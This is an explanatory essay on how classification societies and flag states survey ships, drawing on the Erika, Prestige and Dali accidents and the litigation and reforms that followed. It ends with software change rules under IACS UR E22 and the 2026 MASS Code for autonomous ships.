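Many flag states don't have enough technical staff, or staff in enough ports, to do all these inspections themselves, so they authorise other bodies, usually classification societies, to do them as recognised organisations. Each flag state decides how much to delegate. In most cases the society may order repairs on the state's behalf and invalidate the statutory certificate if the owner doesn't make them.

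An IACS member society generally won't do statutory work on a ship that another society classes, apart from checks on safety management and security. One surveyor can therefore often examine the *Linnet* for both class and statutory purposes in one visit. This is efficient, but a mistake in the survey can end up in both sets of certificates.

The two kinds of certificate also depend on each other legally. SOLAS requires ships to comply with the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised society, or with national standards that are equally safe. If a ship covered by SOLAS loses its class, the society's letter must also state that certain statutory certificates are no longer valid. This is usually much worse for the owner than losing class alone, because without those certificates the *Linnet* could not lawfully keep trading between countries.

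A ship whose class is suspended could also lose its insurance, because marine policies commonly require the ship to stay in class. The suspension may end the cover or give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim. This gives owners a reason to meet the society's requirements even if it has no legal power over them.

Port inspectors, who work for the country the ship is visiting, provide another check and can detain a foreign ship they consider dangerous. Neither the owner nor the society chooses when they come, so their visits can catch problems that both have missed or ignored. The society may send its own surveyor while the inspectors are aboard.

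### Who checks the societies

More than 50 organisations worldwide offer some kind of ship classification, and their standards vary. Seven leading societies formed the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in 1968. Its members agree on minimum technical requirements and include them in their own rules, which can be stricter.

A member can also opt out, but it must declare a reservation and give technical reasons, which IACS publishes. The January 2026 list (IACS, 2026) shows that DNV, a large society with Norwegian origins, has a reservation about part of the requirements for hull surveys. DNV has also declined to adopt a requirement on annual and intermediate surveys, arguing that the text deals with IMO's rules and adds nothing specific to classification. Members cannot make reservations about the common structural rules for bulk carriers and double-hull oil tankers.

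IACS calls a classification society independent because it has no commercial interest in building, owning, operating or insuring ships. But it does have a commercial interest in being hired by shipowners. To guard against lax work, IACS requires its members to follow a quality scheme in which outside auditors check their work.

These audits have had some effect. Auditors faulted several societies for failing to suspend the class of ships whose extensions ran out while the ships were still in port or in a shipyard completing their special surveys. In 2015 IACS amended its procedure to let such ships keep their class. The change is reasonable, because a ship that isn't sailing poses little danger at sea, but it also meant that the audited organisations rewrote the rule they had broken.

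Owners who dislike a society's decision can try another one, so IACS has a procedure for transfers. The new society has to tell the old one when it issues its first certificate. The European Commission raised concerns that essential plans, such as those for fire protection, were sometimes unavailable after passenger ships had changed societies. Since January 2026, owners of passenger ships have had to submit more of these plans when they change societies.

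Some ships are classed by two societies at once. If one society suspends a ship's class for technical reasons, it must tell the other within five working days. The second society must then suspend its class too, unless it can document that the first was wrong.

### Alternatives to one large survey

A special survey can keep a ship out of service for weeks, which costs the owner money. Classification societies have developed several ways to spread out the work or replace some of it.

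Under a continuous survey, the surveyor examines part of the hull or machinery each year, so that every required item is examined within the five years. DNV's software uses the ship's age, the rules and the record of earlier surveys to determine what is left to inspect. The *Linnet*'s owner could have more compartments examined in a quiet year than in a busy one. Missing an item doesn't automatically suspend the ship's class, but the surveyor has to deal with it at the annual survey. If the owner neither has it surveyed nor agrees a postponement, the society starts the suspension procedure.

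DNV believes that the continuous scheme, in which a surveyor examines some part of the hull in depth every year, gives a better overall picture of a ship's condition. It could well be right, since the surveyor might notice a trend sooner. But the results for different compartments could be several years apart, and nobody would examine the whole hull at one time. Ships in the enhanced survey programme, which include many of those whose failure would do the most damage, cannot use the continuous scheme for their hulls.

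Planned maintenance schemes rely more on the ship's own crew. Most engine parts are hard to examine without dismantling them, and doing so only for a surveyor can waste time and introduce new faults. Instead, the owner submits a maintenance plan for the society to approve. The crew carry it out and keep records, and the society audits the scheme each year.

Under Bureau Veritas's scheme for naval ships, an authorised chief engineer can survey certain machinery, including diesel engines, pumps, compressors and generators. A surveyor later carries out a confirmatory survey. Bureau Veritas can suspend the engineer's authorisation or withdraw its approval of the whole scheme. The scheme makes good use of people who know the machinery well, but they also work for the owner.

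Condition monitoring replaces some fixed inspection intervals with measurements. Sensors might track a bearing's vibration so that engineers open up the machine when the readings change rather than on a set date. Bureau Veritas surveys the monitoring equipment at installation and again once the system is in use, then audits it annually. Without these checks, a faulty sensor could make a worn bearing appear healthy.

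Societies have started to extend the same approach from machinery to structure. In January 2026 Bureau Veritas introduced a notation for certain liquefied gas carriers with equipment that monitors their cargo tanks. The aim is to allow more time between internal examinations, which are awkward because the crew must first empty the tanks and clear them of gas.

Surveyors can inspect parts of a ship remotely during a survey, for example with a drone in a cargo hold or an underwater vehicle along the hull. IACS's hull survey requirements have a section on these techniques. A camera can reach the top of a hold without scaffolding, which saves money and spares people from dangerous climbs. It is less useful for judging whether a patch of rust is only on the surface. A surveyor standing next to the rust can test this with a hammer.

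## Erika, Prestige and Dali: accidents to ships that were in class

*Erika*, *Prestige* and *Dali* were all in class when their accidents happened. The tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in December 1999, 18 days after a surveyor had been aboard. The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, six months after its last survey. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power in Baltimore and hit a bridge, which collapsed, killing six people.

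### The Erika's ballast tanks

A Japanese yard built the *Erika* in 1975. By 1999 it had sailed under eight names and three flags, and four classification societies, all members of IACS, had classed it in turn. The fullest account of its loss is the *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* by CPEM, the French commission that investigates accidents at sea. The commission never established with certainty who ultimately owned the ship.

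The trouble began in the No. 2 wing tanks, two tanks towards the front. They originally carried oil, which protects steel. From 1990 the owners used them for ballast, the sea water that steadies a ship when it has little cargo. The steel had almost no protective coating left, and hot cargo in the next tank caused condensation that made the corrosion worse. At a special survey in 1993, important parts of the ship's structure had already lost 10% or more of their thickness. In April 1997 Bureau Veritas, which then classed the ship, found losses of up to 19% in the No. 2 tanks, judged their condition unacceptable and required repairs.

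In February 1998 the owner was thinking of moving the ship to the Italian society RINA, whose surveyor spent two days aboard. Some of the deck plating had lost between 18% and 68% of its thickness, and there were holes in it. The surveyor could not examine the starboard No. 2 tank or the cargo tanks because the ship was handling cargo, but still reported that RINA should not accept the ship without major repairs.

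The owner obtained a short extension from Bureau Veritas, took the ship to a yard in Montenegro in June and transferred it to RINA there. RINA's special survey lasted until 15 August. A contractor measured the steel at about 7,000 points, which CPEM considered too few for a ship of this size. The tops of several frames in the No. 2 tanks had lost about a quarter of their thickness. The yard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel, including many of these frame tops.

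RINA gave the *Erika* its highest class, although the repairs had their own faults. The yard replaced some deck plates that were originally 16 mm thick with plates of 14 mm or even 12 mm, apparently because it had no 16 mm steel. Nobody checked the welds with X-rays or ultrasound. The local surveyor didn't send the thickness measurements to RINA's head office for analysis until September, when the ship was already back at work.

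The next annual survey was due between 15 May and 15 November 1999. A RINA surveyor examined the engine in August but left the hull until 22 November, a week late. Under the current IACS procedure, the ship's class would normally have been suspended automatically. The surveyor saw corrosion and thinning in the No. 2 tanks, did not measure it, and required measurements by the end of January 2000. CPEM thought the inspection of the starboard tank could only have been cursory. It also found the demand for measurements more worrying because a routine annual survey doesn't normally lead to one.

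A contractor reportedly came aboard at the next port to take the measurements but postponed the work because some equipment was missing. Nobody came at the following two ports. On 8 December the *Erika* left Dunkirk for Italy with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship was in class, and the deadline was more than seven weeks away.

Three days later, in a gale in the Bay of Biscay, the ship began to lean to starboard. According to CPEM, the wall between a full cargo tank and the starboard No. 2 tank had cracked, and oil was pouring through. The surrounding frames then weakened, the side of the ship tore away early the next morning, and the hull broke in two at about 8:20. Helicopters rescued all 26 crew. Much of the oil escaped and fouled several hundred kilometres of coast. After its own investigation, RINA said that the first crack was low in the hull and that people had misjudged and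 mishandled it, according to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*. CPEM also criticised the crew's and manager's response, but concluded that nothing could have saved a ship in that condition.

CPEM's engineers used the measurements from 1998 to calculate that the hull's resistance to bending was still 3% to 6% above the IACS minimum for a ship in service. The calculation assumed that all the parts were still properly joined, but the ship failed because one of them was not.

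The master knew that the No. 2 tanks were badly corroded, but he drew no conclusion about the strength of the hull. He also knew that an IACS member had carried out a special survey the year before and given the ship its highest class. The certificate may have done some harm by reassuring him, even though he had seen the rust himself.

### The Prestige and the tank nobody entered

The *Prestige* was a larger tanker of similar age. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) classed it from its launch in 1976 until it sank. The survey history below comes from a US appeals court judgment, Livingston (2012), in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping*.

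The *Prestige* had its last special survey in Guangzhou, China, in April and May 2001. On 23 May the ABS office in Hong Kong faxed summaries of the results to headquarters in Houston, which issued a new five-year certificate the next day, before it had received the full report on the thickness of the steel. At the last annual survey, in the United Arab Emirates in May 2002, the surveyor kept the ship in class after some repairs.

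On 13 November 2002, part of the Prestige's internal structure failed. Six days later the ship sank 140 miles off the Spanish coast, after spilling some 63,000 tons of oil (gCaptain, *ABS Cleared in ‘Prestige’ Liability Suit*, 2012). Both sides in the court case accepted that the failure began in a tank that the surveyor had not inspected in May. Spain argued that a wall had given way between a cargo tank and a wing tank that could carry either cargo or ballast.

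ABS had received several warnings about the ship or others like it. In 1997 it put the *Prestige* on an internal watch list because port inspectors had detained it repeatedly. In 1998 one of its surveyors recommended downgrading the recorded condition of some ballast tanks, which would have required annual examinations, but ABS did not do so. The failure did not begin in those tanks. An ABS subsidiary had also used a computer model called SafeHull to predict where two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the *Prestige* would crack and corrode. ABS never passed the results to the surveyors who examined the *Prestige*. Its chief surveyor testified that sister ships develop different faults, depending on their cargoes, routes and the temperature of the water. Such differences are a good reason not to assume that the *Prestige* had the same cracks, but they don't justify withholding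 results that could have helped the surveyors decide where to look first.

Finally, Spain said the ship's master had faxed a warning about serious structural and mechanical problems in August 2002 and asked for an emergency inspection. ABS disputed receiving it. The fax was addressed to the subsidiary that sold SafeHull, and the court saw no evidence that it reached ABS itself.

### Suing a classification society

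Spain sued ABS in New York for more than $1 billion. It lost twice, for different reasons.

The trial judge held that ABS owed Spain no duty of care (Swain (2010), in *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al*). ABS had received less than $100,000 for the 2001 survey and had stated in its certificate that it made no representations to third parties. The owner also controlled the ship and had a legal duty to keep it seaworthy that it could not delegate. The judge worried that the rule Spain proposed would make a society liable to anyone whom any ship in its class might foreseeably harm.

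The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that ABS owed Spain a duty, and asked whether a jury could find that ABS had been reckless. Spain had conceded that carelessness alone was not enough. The court found too little evidence of recklessness, partly because Spain had based its case on decisions by senior staff in the United States, while most of the disputed conduct took place in China and the Emirates. The court also found that issuing the certificate before the thickness report arrived was not reckless, since Houston had been told in a summary that the field office had reviewed the measurements.

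ABS's victory is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its surveys. The two sides disagreed about whether the 2001 survey was adequate, and no court in this case decided that question.

France treated RINA more severely. In 2008 a criminal court in Paris convicted it of causing pollution, along with the *Erika*'s owner, the ship's manager and the oil company Total. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. A classification society can thus face very different legal risks for similar work, depending on where the oil comes ashore.

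### The Dali's loose wire and fuel pump

The *Dali* accident began with a loose wire in a switchboard rather than a corroded hull, according to NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. A misplaced label band kept the wire from fitting securely into its terminal. At 1:25 a.m. on 26 March 2024, as the ship was leaving Baltimore, the bad connection caused a circuit breaker to open and the lights went out. The *Dali* hit the bridge about four minutes later.

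The first blackout on the Dali stopped the pumps for the steering gear and for cooling the main engine, gCaptain reports. It also stopped a flushing pump, meant for cleaning out fuel pipes, that the crew had been using to feed fuel to the generators. Unlike the proper supply pumps, the flushing pump did not restart automatically after a power cut. The generators ran short of fuel, and the ship lost power a second time.

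A surveyor looking over a working switchboard would have had very little chance of finding the wire. Investigators took a month to trace it even though they knew that something had tripped the breaker, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025). WorkBoat reports that investigators believe the wire was badly seated when the ship was built, a decade earlier. If so, the fault was there when the *Dali* first entered class, and surveyors missed it then and at every later survey.

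Better inspection methods might have helped. The NTSB criticised the lack of specific guidance on inspecting electrical connections, and made recommendations to ClassNK, the Japanese society that classed the *Dali*. The NTSB's report also discusses infrared cameras, which can show loose connections because these often run hot. But a camera finds only connections that are hot during the inspection, and a wire that carries a small control signal may give off little heat.

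The misuse of the pump would have been much easier to find. A surveyor could have asked an engineer which pump was supplying the generators, or watched what happened when the power went off. But the pump itself was in order, so the crew could have switched back to the proper pumps for the day of the survey and returned to their usual practice afterwards. According to Good Morning America, the NTSB blamed the ship's operator, Synergy, for not stopping the misuse.

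The *Dali*'s two blackouts in port the day before the accident were a warning. A crew member's mistake caused the first, and the second happened because the flushing pump had shut off. If a blackout had automatically required an examination before departure, an inspector would have had a good chance of finding the problem with the pump, though probably not the one with the wire.

### Why the surveys failed

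People often explain accidents to ships in class by saying that surveyors examine only samples, ships deteriorate between surveys, owners make changes without telling anyone, or owners pay the classification society and can switch to a more lenient one. The Erika, Prestige and Dali accidents support some of these explanations much better than others.

| Explanation | *Erika* | *Prestige* | *Dali* |
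|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyors examine only a sample | Partly: too few measurements, but surveyors knew which tanks were bad | Strong support: nobody inspected the critical tank in 2002 | Strong support: one wire among thousands |
| The ship decays between surveys | Strong support: rapid corrosion after August 1998 | Plausible, but the court did not establish it | Little support: the wire was probably loose from the start |
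| Nobody reports an alteration | Little support: the yard cut openings without approval, but RINA's surveyor oversaw their closure | No support in the US judgments | Partly: the crew misused a pump |
| The owner pays the society | Possible | Possible | Not among the NTSB's safety issues |
| The owner moves to a more lenient society | Possible, with evidence on both sides | Ruled out: ABS classed the ship throughout | Not among the NTSB's safety issues |

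Payment is the hardest of these to judge. The *Erika*'s owner or manager paid for the work of almost everyone who certified the ship, including RINA's surveyors, RINA's auditors of the company that managed the ship, and even the firm that inspected it for Malta, its flag state. Supervisors in ABS's Dubai office failed to support a surveyor who had clashed with the *Prestige*'s operators in 2000 over the ship's condition. Nobody proved that the supervisors wanted to keep a customer, though that is a plausible motive.

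The *Erika* is also evidence against the simple version of this theory. In August 1999 RINA audited the ship's manager, Panship, found serious failings and recommended that Malta suspend the company's safety certificate, even though Panship was a paying client. Malta failed to act. CPEM thought a suspension might have changed what happened in December.

Inspectors whom the owner did not pay also missed the problem. Oil companies inspected the *Erika* seven times in its last year to decide whether to hire it, and had every reason to be strict. Port inspectors examined it at least once a year from 1996 and detained it twice. None of them examined the ballast tanks, mainly because the ship was loading or unloading when they came. Some of the oil companies' reports repeated what the master had told them. An inspection in Sardinia in May 1999 was officially "extended" but covered only the ship's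 certificates. The inspectors found no fault with these and removed the inspection priority Norway had requested. Independent inspectors are of limited use if they cannot enter the tanks, and of even less use if they rely on the certificates they are supposed to check.

It is also unclear whether the *Erika*'s owner went looking for a lenient society. The timing is suspicious, because the ship left Bureau Veritas just as an expensive special survey was due. But RINA first refused the ship, and the owner then paid for repairs. CPEM did not show that Bureau Veritas would have demanded more. The stronger criticism is that RINA approved the repairs after a rushed survey. Owner and society should have started planning the survey almost a year ahead, and the change of society left no time for that.

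### Reforms after the Erika and Prestige

In February 2000, two months after the *Erika* sank, ABS proposed that the leading societies tighten their rules for older tankers. Livingston describes what happened to three of the proposals.

One proposal would have required surveyors to enter every ballast tank each year once a ship was 15 years old. The classification societies adopted this only for ballast tanks next to cargo tanks with heating coils, as on the *Erika*. The *Prestige* then failed in a tank that could hold either cargo or ballast, which even the original proposal did not cover. In October 2001, after a structural failure on another tanker, the *Castor*, ABS concluded that such tanks needed the same annual inspection. It had not put this into effect when its surveyor examined the *Prestige* seven months later.

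Another proposal required two surveyors at the special surveys of older ships. On a large tanker, a second surveyor may notice what the first has missed and can back up an unpopular judgment. The requirement took effect on 1 July 2001, six weeks after the *Prestige*'s special survey ended. The societies did not adopt the third proposal, which would have made computer analysis of metal fatigue compulsory for older ships.

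ABS also announced that it would review the survey records of the 900 ships in its class that were more than 20 years old, but it never did so in any meaningful way. Outsiders could not enforce this promise, and the court refused to treat it as creating a legal duty to review later reports.

Other reforms dealt with owners who change societies. A transfer procedure already existed when the Erika moved from Bureau Veritas to RINA in 1998, and it required RINA to take over the repairs that Bureau Veritas had demanded. But in November 1999, well over a year after the transfer, an inspector for Exxon found that some of the drawings the procedure required were still missing. CPEM recommended that the old society hand over its complete file, and EU Regulation 391/2009 now requires EU-recognised societies to do this. Under the regulation, an owner can still leave a strict society, but the new society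 cannot issue certificates until the owner has completed any overdue surveys and repairs.

The *Erika* would have passed part of this test. Its measurements were not due until January 2000, so nothing would have been overdue if the owner had changed societies again in December 1999. The new society would have learned about the problem from the file, but it would still have had to decide how urgent the problem was.

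The same regulation requires the European Commission to assess each recognised society at least every two years, and requires the societies to maintain an independent body to assess and certify their quality systems. The Commission can fine a society that breaches its obligations up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the work the regulation covers, and can withdraw its recognition. Losing recognition is probably a more serious threat than a fine, because a society that EU countries cannot authorise is much less useful to a shipowner.

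Publishing inspection results works through the society's reputation instead. Under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum, European port authorities publish how often their inspectors detain ships for faults they attribute to each society's work. A poor record also makes a society's ships more likely to be inspected, which can delay them and gives owners a reason to prefer a stricter society. However, the figures only reflect what port inspectors can see. Most of the faults they recorded on the *Erika* concerned equipment such as lifeboats, fire-fighting gear and the engine, and none concerned the tanks that failed.

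CPEM also wanted societies to share information about serious problems in sister ships. A Japanese yard had built eight tankers to the *Erika*'s design, and most of them developed structural problems, but the societies that classed them did not exchange information. MarineLink reports that RINA said it had acted correctly, although it had not gathered information on the sister ships. Sharing this information might have been the cheapest of all the reforms. A surveyor who knew in 1998 that deck stiffeners had come loose on several of these ships would have had good reason to test the *Erika*'s welds properly.

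### Do surveys reduce accidents?

Accident reports are a poor guide to how well surveys prevent accidents, because they cover only ships that had accidents despite being surveyed. Bureau Veritas had the *Erika*'s worst frames replaced in 1997, which may have prevented an earlier accident, but the repair appears in CPEM's report only because the ship later sank.

Accident rates don't reliably show which societies have better surveyors, because owners choose their society. One that accepts many worn-out ships will have more accidents even if its surveyors are excellent. Accident rates also depend on the type of trade. CPEM found that 49% of the ships that major European operators used for heavy, dirty oil products were more than 20 years old. A society that classed many such ships would compare badly with one that mainly classed new ships.

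Comparing ships that are inspected often with ships that are seldom inspected can mislead, because inspectors tend to visit riskier ships more. Port authorities pick out ships with bad records. Oil companies inspected the *Erika* often partly because it was old and they hired it only for single voyages. Across a fleet, the ships inspected most could therefore have more accidents even if every inspection made the ship safer.

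The *Erika*'s sister ships allow a fairer comparison, since they had the same design and builder and were nearly the same age. Workers replaced 185 tonnes of steel on one of them, the *Fenerbahçe*, in 1995 and another 650 tonnes at its special survey in 2000. The *Erika* had about 100 tonnes replaced in 1998. RINA may have asked for too little steel to be replaced, but the *Fenerbahçe* may also have been in worse condition, or surveyors may have become stricter after hearing about the *Erika*. Eight ships with different cargoes and owners are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

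Comparing the number of oil spills before and after the reforms is not enough to judge them, because governments also phased out single-hulled tankers after the *Erika* and *Prestige* sank. That would have reduced spills even if surveys had stayed the same. For a more convincing test, researchers could give randomly chosen ships an extra tank inspection, then compare their later accidents with those of similar ships that were not chosen. The test would need many ships because serious accidents are rare, and researchers would have to pay owners to stop handling cargo during the inspections.

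## Software updates and autonomous ships: IACS rules and the 2026 MASS Code

Software updates are harder to detect than the rust that the *Erika*'s last surveyor could see in its ballast tanks. A surveyor who looks at a ship's control computer cannot tell whether a supplier has updated it since the last visit unless the screen shows a version number or somebody kept a record.

The classification societies' rules for software therefore rely heavily on records. The main rules are in IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), better known as UR E22 (a "unified requirement", or UR, is one of IACS's minimum standards). UR E22 covers ordinary software that controls or monitors a ship's machinery and safety equipment, and it doesn't mention AI. In May 2026 IMO adopted a separate code for autonomous ships, on which software may decide how to steer around other vessels.

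### How UR E22 ranks a ship's software

UR E22 sorts systems into three categories according to what could happen if they failed.

| Category | Effect of a failure | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | No dangerous situation | Entertainment, closed-circuit television, fuel monitoring |
| II | Danger could eventually follow | Fuel treatment, machinery alarms, inert gas systems |
| III | Danger could follow immediately | Propulsion control, steering control, electric power |

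These examples are only a guide, because the same system can matter more on one ship than on another. If the right category is unclear, the society can ask for a risk assessment. For category I systems, it normally checks only that they belong in that category and cannot interfere with more important systems. A language model that recommended films to the crew would be in category I, but the same model would be in category III if it controlled the engine.

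UR E22 categorizes the system rather than the update, so it mostly avoids the problems of a rule based on the size of a change. Steering is a category III system, so somebody has to assess even a one-line change to its software before installing it.

The current version of UR E22 applies to ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024. Owners of other ships can use it as voluntary guidance. The *Linnet*, ordered in March 2024, therefore falls under the previous version, from 2016, and a ship ordered before 2008 falls under no version. If the *Linnet*'s owner had ordered a sister ship, the *Siskin*, in September 2024, the current version would apply to the *Siskin*'s software, even if the two ships looked identical.

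### Tests in the factory and on board

Each category II or III system on the *Siskin* needs its own certificate from the classification society. A society can also grant type approval, which approves the design of a standard product once for many ships. Type approval normally does not replace the certificate for the system on an individual ship, because settings and connections vary. They also vary when hospitals add their own prompts and tools to a language model.

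The supplier of the *Siskin*'s steering control system tests it first, simulating faults as realistically as possible. The software tests must include black-box tests, in which the tester changes the inputs and watches the outputs without needing to know how the software works. Engineers can test a neural network in the same way, but they learn only how it behaves on the inputs they try.

A factory acceptance test follows. The society approves the test plan in advance and a surveyor watches the test, which normally uses the hardware and software that will go into the ship. Once the yard has installed the system, a surveyor watches it work with the real steering machinery. Finally, the yard tests the ship's systems together, including how each one responds when another fails. The reports on the factory test and the first onboard test must list the software versions installed at the time, so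 a later surveyor can see which versions passed.

xAI described a similar sequence for Grok. The main thing UR E22 adds is an outsider who approves the test plan before anyone has seen the results.

### Changing software on a ship in service

During construction, the shipyard acts as systems integrator, coordinating the suppliers of the ship's software. After delivery, the owner takes over this role unless it appoints another company and tells the classification society.

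UR E22 defines change broadly. Its examples include a new version of bought-in software, new hardware, altered control logic and changes to configurable parameters. A technician who adjusts a setting without writing any code has therefore changed the system. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is editing the system prompt.

Suppose the supplier wants to install new steering software on the *Siskin* in June 2028. Before installation, an impact analysis must determine how critical the change is, which documents and tests it affects, and who needs to know about it or approve it. The supplier must then test the software in-house. Once the software is on the ship, tests must confirm that the update has the intended effect, and a regression test must check that it has not harmed functions meant to stay the same.

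The crew or supplier must also be able to restore the previous version if the update fails. If they restore it, they must document the reversal and look for the underlying cause. The impact analysis can justify skipping some of these steps for a minor change, but every change needs a record of its purpose, a description, the main conclusions of the impact analysis, the new version number and the test results.

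The classification society generally checks the procedures and change records at the annual survey. Since annual surveys can be nearly eighteen months apart, the *Siskin*'s new steering software could run for well over a year before a surveyor reads about it. The society can examine a change beforehand if the change needs its approval, but IACS does not list which changes do. The supplier and the owner's side have to settle this in the impact analysis, and both have reasons to prefer a quick installation.

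The rules on versions are stricter. Suppliers must be able to identify every version uniquely, and each system must be able to report its own name, version and manufacturer. A supplier that gave successive models the same name, as DeepSeek did, would break these rules. IACS also recommends, but does not require, that systems automatically report the state of their software to a central log on the ship. Willison recommended the same kind of automatic record for Grok's prompts.

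But UR E22 excludes systems that fall under statutory regulations, such as the navigation and radio equipment required by SOLAS. So it may not cover the software that matters most on an autonomous ship.

### The MASS Code and its certificate

Software that navigates a ship is a main subject of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the Maritime Safety Committee adopted as resolution MSC.595(111). The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not binding. Governments will first try it out in what IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) calls an experience-building phase. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

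The Code covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, if the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for them. The ship can still have a crew. The technology has to add to or replace work that the crew would otherwise do, so highly automated machinery alone doesn't bring a ship under the Code. A human master remains responsible at all times, and may work from a remote operations centre ashore if nobody is aboard.

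Suppose the *Siskin*'s owner fits an autonomous navigation system. On the open sea, the system keeps a lookout and avoids other ships while an operator ashore supervises. The master and a small crew stay aboard and take over near ports.

The flag state, or a recognised organisation acting for it, examines the ship and issues a MASS Safety Certificate. The approval process has five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The aim is to make the ship as safe as a conventional one. Simulation can support the tests but should not replace trials with the full-scale ship.

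The certificate comes with a MASS Record, which describes the ship's autonomous functions, the survey requirements for its systems, the division of work between people and software, any departures from other rules, and the approved remote operations centres. Each centre also needs a certificate for every ship it operates. Annual, intermediate and renewal surveys follow the same timetable as the ship's SOLAS surveys.

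### The operational envelope and fallback states

The approval is based on a document called the concept of operations, which explains what the ship will do, where, and how people will supervise it or intervene. It also sets out the operational envelope, meaning the ship's capabilities and the limits within which it can operate safely. For the *Siskin*, the limits might include a maximum wave height and no more than eight other ships within six nautical miles.

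Each autonomous system also has its own limits, called its operational design domain. The *Siskin*'s cameras might need at least two miles of visibility. If fog cuts visibility below that, the cameras are outside their domain, but the ship can stay within its envelope if radar is enough for safe navigation. IMO calls this a degraded state.

If the radar then fails too, the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a fallback state that its designers chose and tested in advance. The *Siskin* might slow down and call the master to the bridge. It should also alert the operator ashore. A ship may need several fallback states, because stopping could be sensible on the open sea but dangerous in a busy channel. If the fallback doesn't work, the crew or operator turns to a contingency plan.

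These limits work well for fog, waves and broken equipment but are less useful when the software's own decisions change. Under the Code, an autonomous system should detect whether it is inside its domain, but a retrained model could be inside it by every measurement and still handle a familiar situation differently than before.

### The Code's rules on change

Several parts of the Code deal with changes after approval, and they have different triggers.

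| Provision | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Additional survey (5.2.2.4) | A major repair, renewal or modification | A surveyor checks that the ship still complies |
| Concept of operations (8.2.5) | Any change to hardware, software, operations or management | Someone re-evaluates the document |
| Risk assessment (6.4.2) | A change to the ship's systems or assumptions that alters the concept of operations | The affected part of the assessment starts again |
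| Lifecycle testing (10.2) | No particular event | Testing and assurance continue throughout the software's life |
| Loss of validity (5.6) | A missed survey or endorsement, or a transfer to another flag | The certificate ceases to be valid |

The first of these provisions would give an outsider the best chance of catching a bad update. The Code lists four examples of major modifications that may require an additional survey: a change to the concept of operations, a repair after a serious failure, a change to the list of remote operations centres, and a replacement or update that "may affect the compatibility, security and stability of any software system".

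The rule on lifecycle testing doesn't specify who should do the testing, how, or how often, so an owner could reasonably claim to comply by relying on the supplier's tests.

The rules on validity are also weaker than they look. Even a large software update does not invalidate the certificate. A missed survey does, but only if the Code sets a deadline for that survey, and it sets none for the additional survey after a modification. It is therefore unclear whether an owner who skipped the additional survey would lose the certificate. Under ordinary classification, by contrast, a society can suspend a ship's class if the owner makes alterations without a surveyor.

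Provisional certificates let a ship start operating while its full-scale tests are still under way. The flag state issues them only after tests of the individual systems and a review of any simulations, and limits them to a particular area and period. During the full-scale tests, the ship should also have extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. Such a restricted trial would suit a ship that has just received a retrained model, but the Code provides for it only before final approval.

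### IACS's proposal to record software versions

Two months before the Code's adoption, IACS tried to make these triggers more precise in its *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), a response to draft certificates and records from China. IACS noted that the draft Code linked software updates to extra surveys, and asked for a section in the Record giving the certified software version. The Record would also show, from the version number, when an update required a new survey or other verification.

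For example, the *Siskin*'s Record might show that the flag state had certified version 4.2 of the navigation software and that version 5.0 would need a survey. A surveyor or port inspector could then compare the Record with the version on the screen in a few minutes. (Car regulations already use version identifiers.)

The committee did not adopt the proposal. The forms in the Code's appendix have no field for the software version and do not indicate when an update requires verification. They have a line for the date of any major repair, renewal or modification, but an owner who considers an update minor would leave it blank. The version number on the Record is for the document itself.

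It is unclear why the committee left the proposal out. IACS may have weakened its case by objecting in the same paper that the draft records had too many fields and suggesting that some be replaced with a reference to the concept of operations.

Suppliers usually choose their own version numbers, so under the proposal a supplier could have avoided a survey by giving a major update a minor number such as 4.3. The flag state would have had to agree in advance which kinds of change required a new main number. Even so, recording the version would have stopped an owner from falsely claiming that the certified software was still running.

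### An update to the *Siskin*'s collision-avoidance model

In September 2028 the supplier of the *Siskin*'s navigation system retrains its collision-avoidance model to reduce unnecessary detours. The new model takes the same radar and camera data as the old one, sends course and speed commands in the same format, and is just as reliable. However, when another ship approaches from starboard, the *Siskin* now begins to turn at a distance of two nautical miles instead of four.

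The Code does not clearly require a survey. The owner could argue that the update doesn't match the Code's example, because the new model is compatible with the rest of the ship, has no new security weakness and runs without crashing. ("Stability" here refers to the software, not to its usual meaning on a ship, resistance to capsizing.)

The flag state could answer that the Code's list contains only examples, and that this model makes some of the most important decisions on the ship. The certificate states that the autonomous functions "have been demonstrated to be safe", and the demonstration used the old model. The flag state's reading is probably the better one, because the survey is meant to check that the ship still complies. But the Code does not define "major", so an owner could reasonably disagree.

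The concept of operations, which the owner should re-evaluate after any software change, including this one, could also lead to a survey. If it states only that the *Siskin* avoids other ships autonomously on the open sea, that is still true, so the owner can leave the document as it is and the rule about repeating the risk assessment doesn't apply.

If the document instead stated that the *Siskin* would begin to give way at three nautical miles or more, the updated ship would no longer comply with it. The owner would have to amend the document or reject the update. An amendment would lead to a new risk assessment of the affected part and would fit one of the Code's examples of a major modification. Whether a surveyor examines the model in 2028 may therefore depend on how much detail the flag state demanded when it first approved the ship.

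A careful owner should notice a problem even with the vaguer document. If the two ships are closing at 20 knots, they are twelve minutes apart at four miles and six minutes apart at two. An operator who waits to see whether the *Siskin* will turn now has half as long to step in if it doesn't. The Code requires that operators have ample time to understand a situation and take control, and the concept of operations is supposed to cover human intervention. The update has therefore affected the operator's job, even though no software in the remote operations centre has changed.

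If the owner misses this, the certificate stays valid until the usual surveys. The annual survey includes tests of the autonomous functions "as appropriate" and a look at operational records, but the surveyor might not test a crossing encounter. The Code requires the ship to keep its logged data for only 30 days, so by the time the surveyor arrives, the ship may have no examples of the old model's decisions to compare with the new ones.

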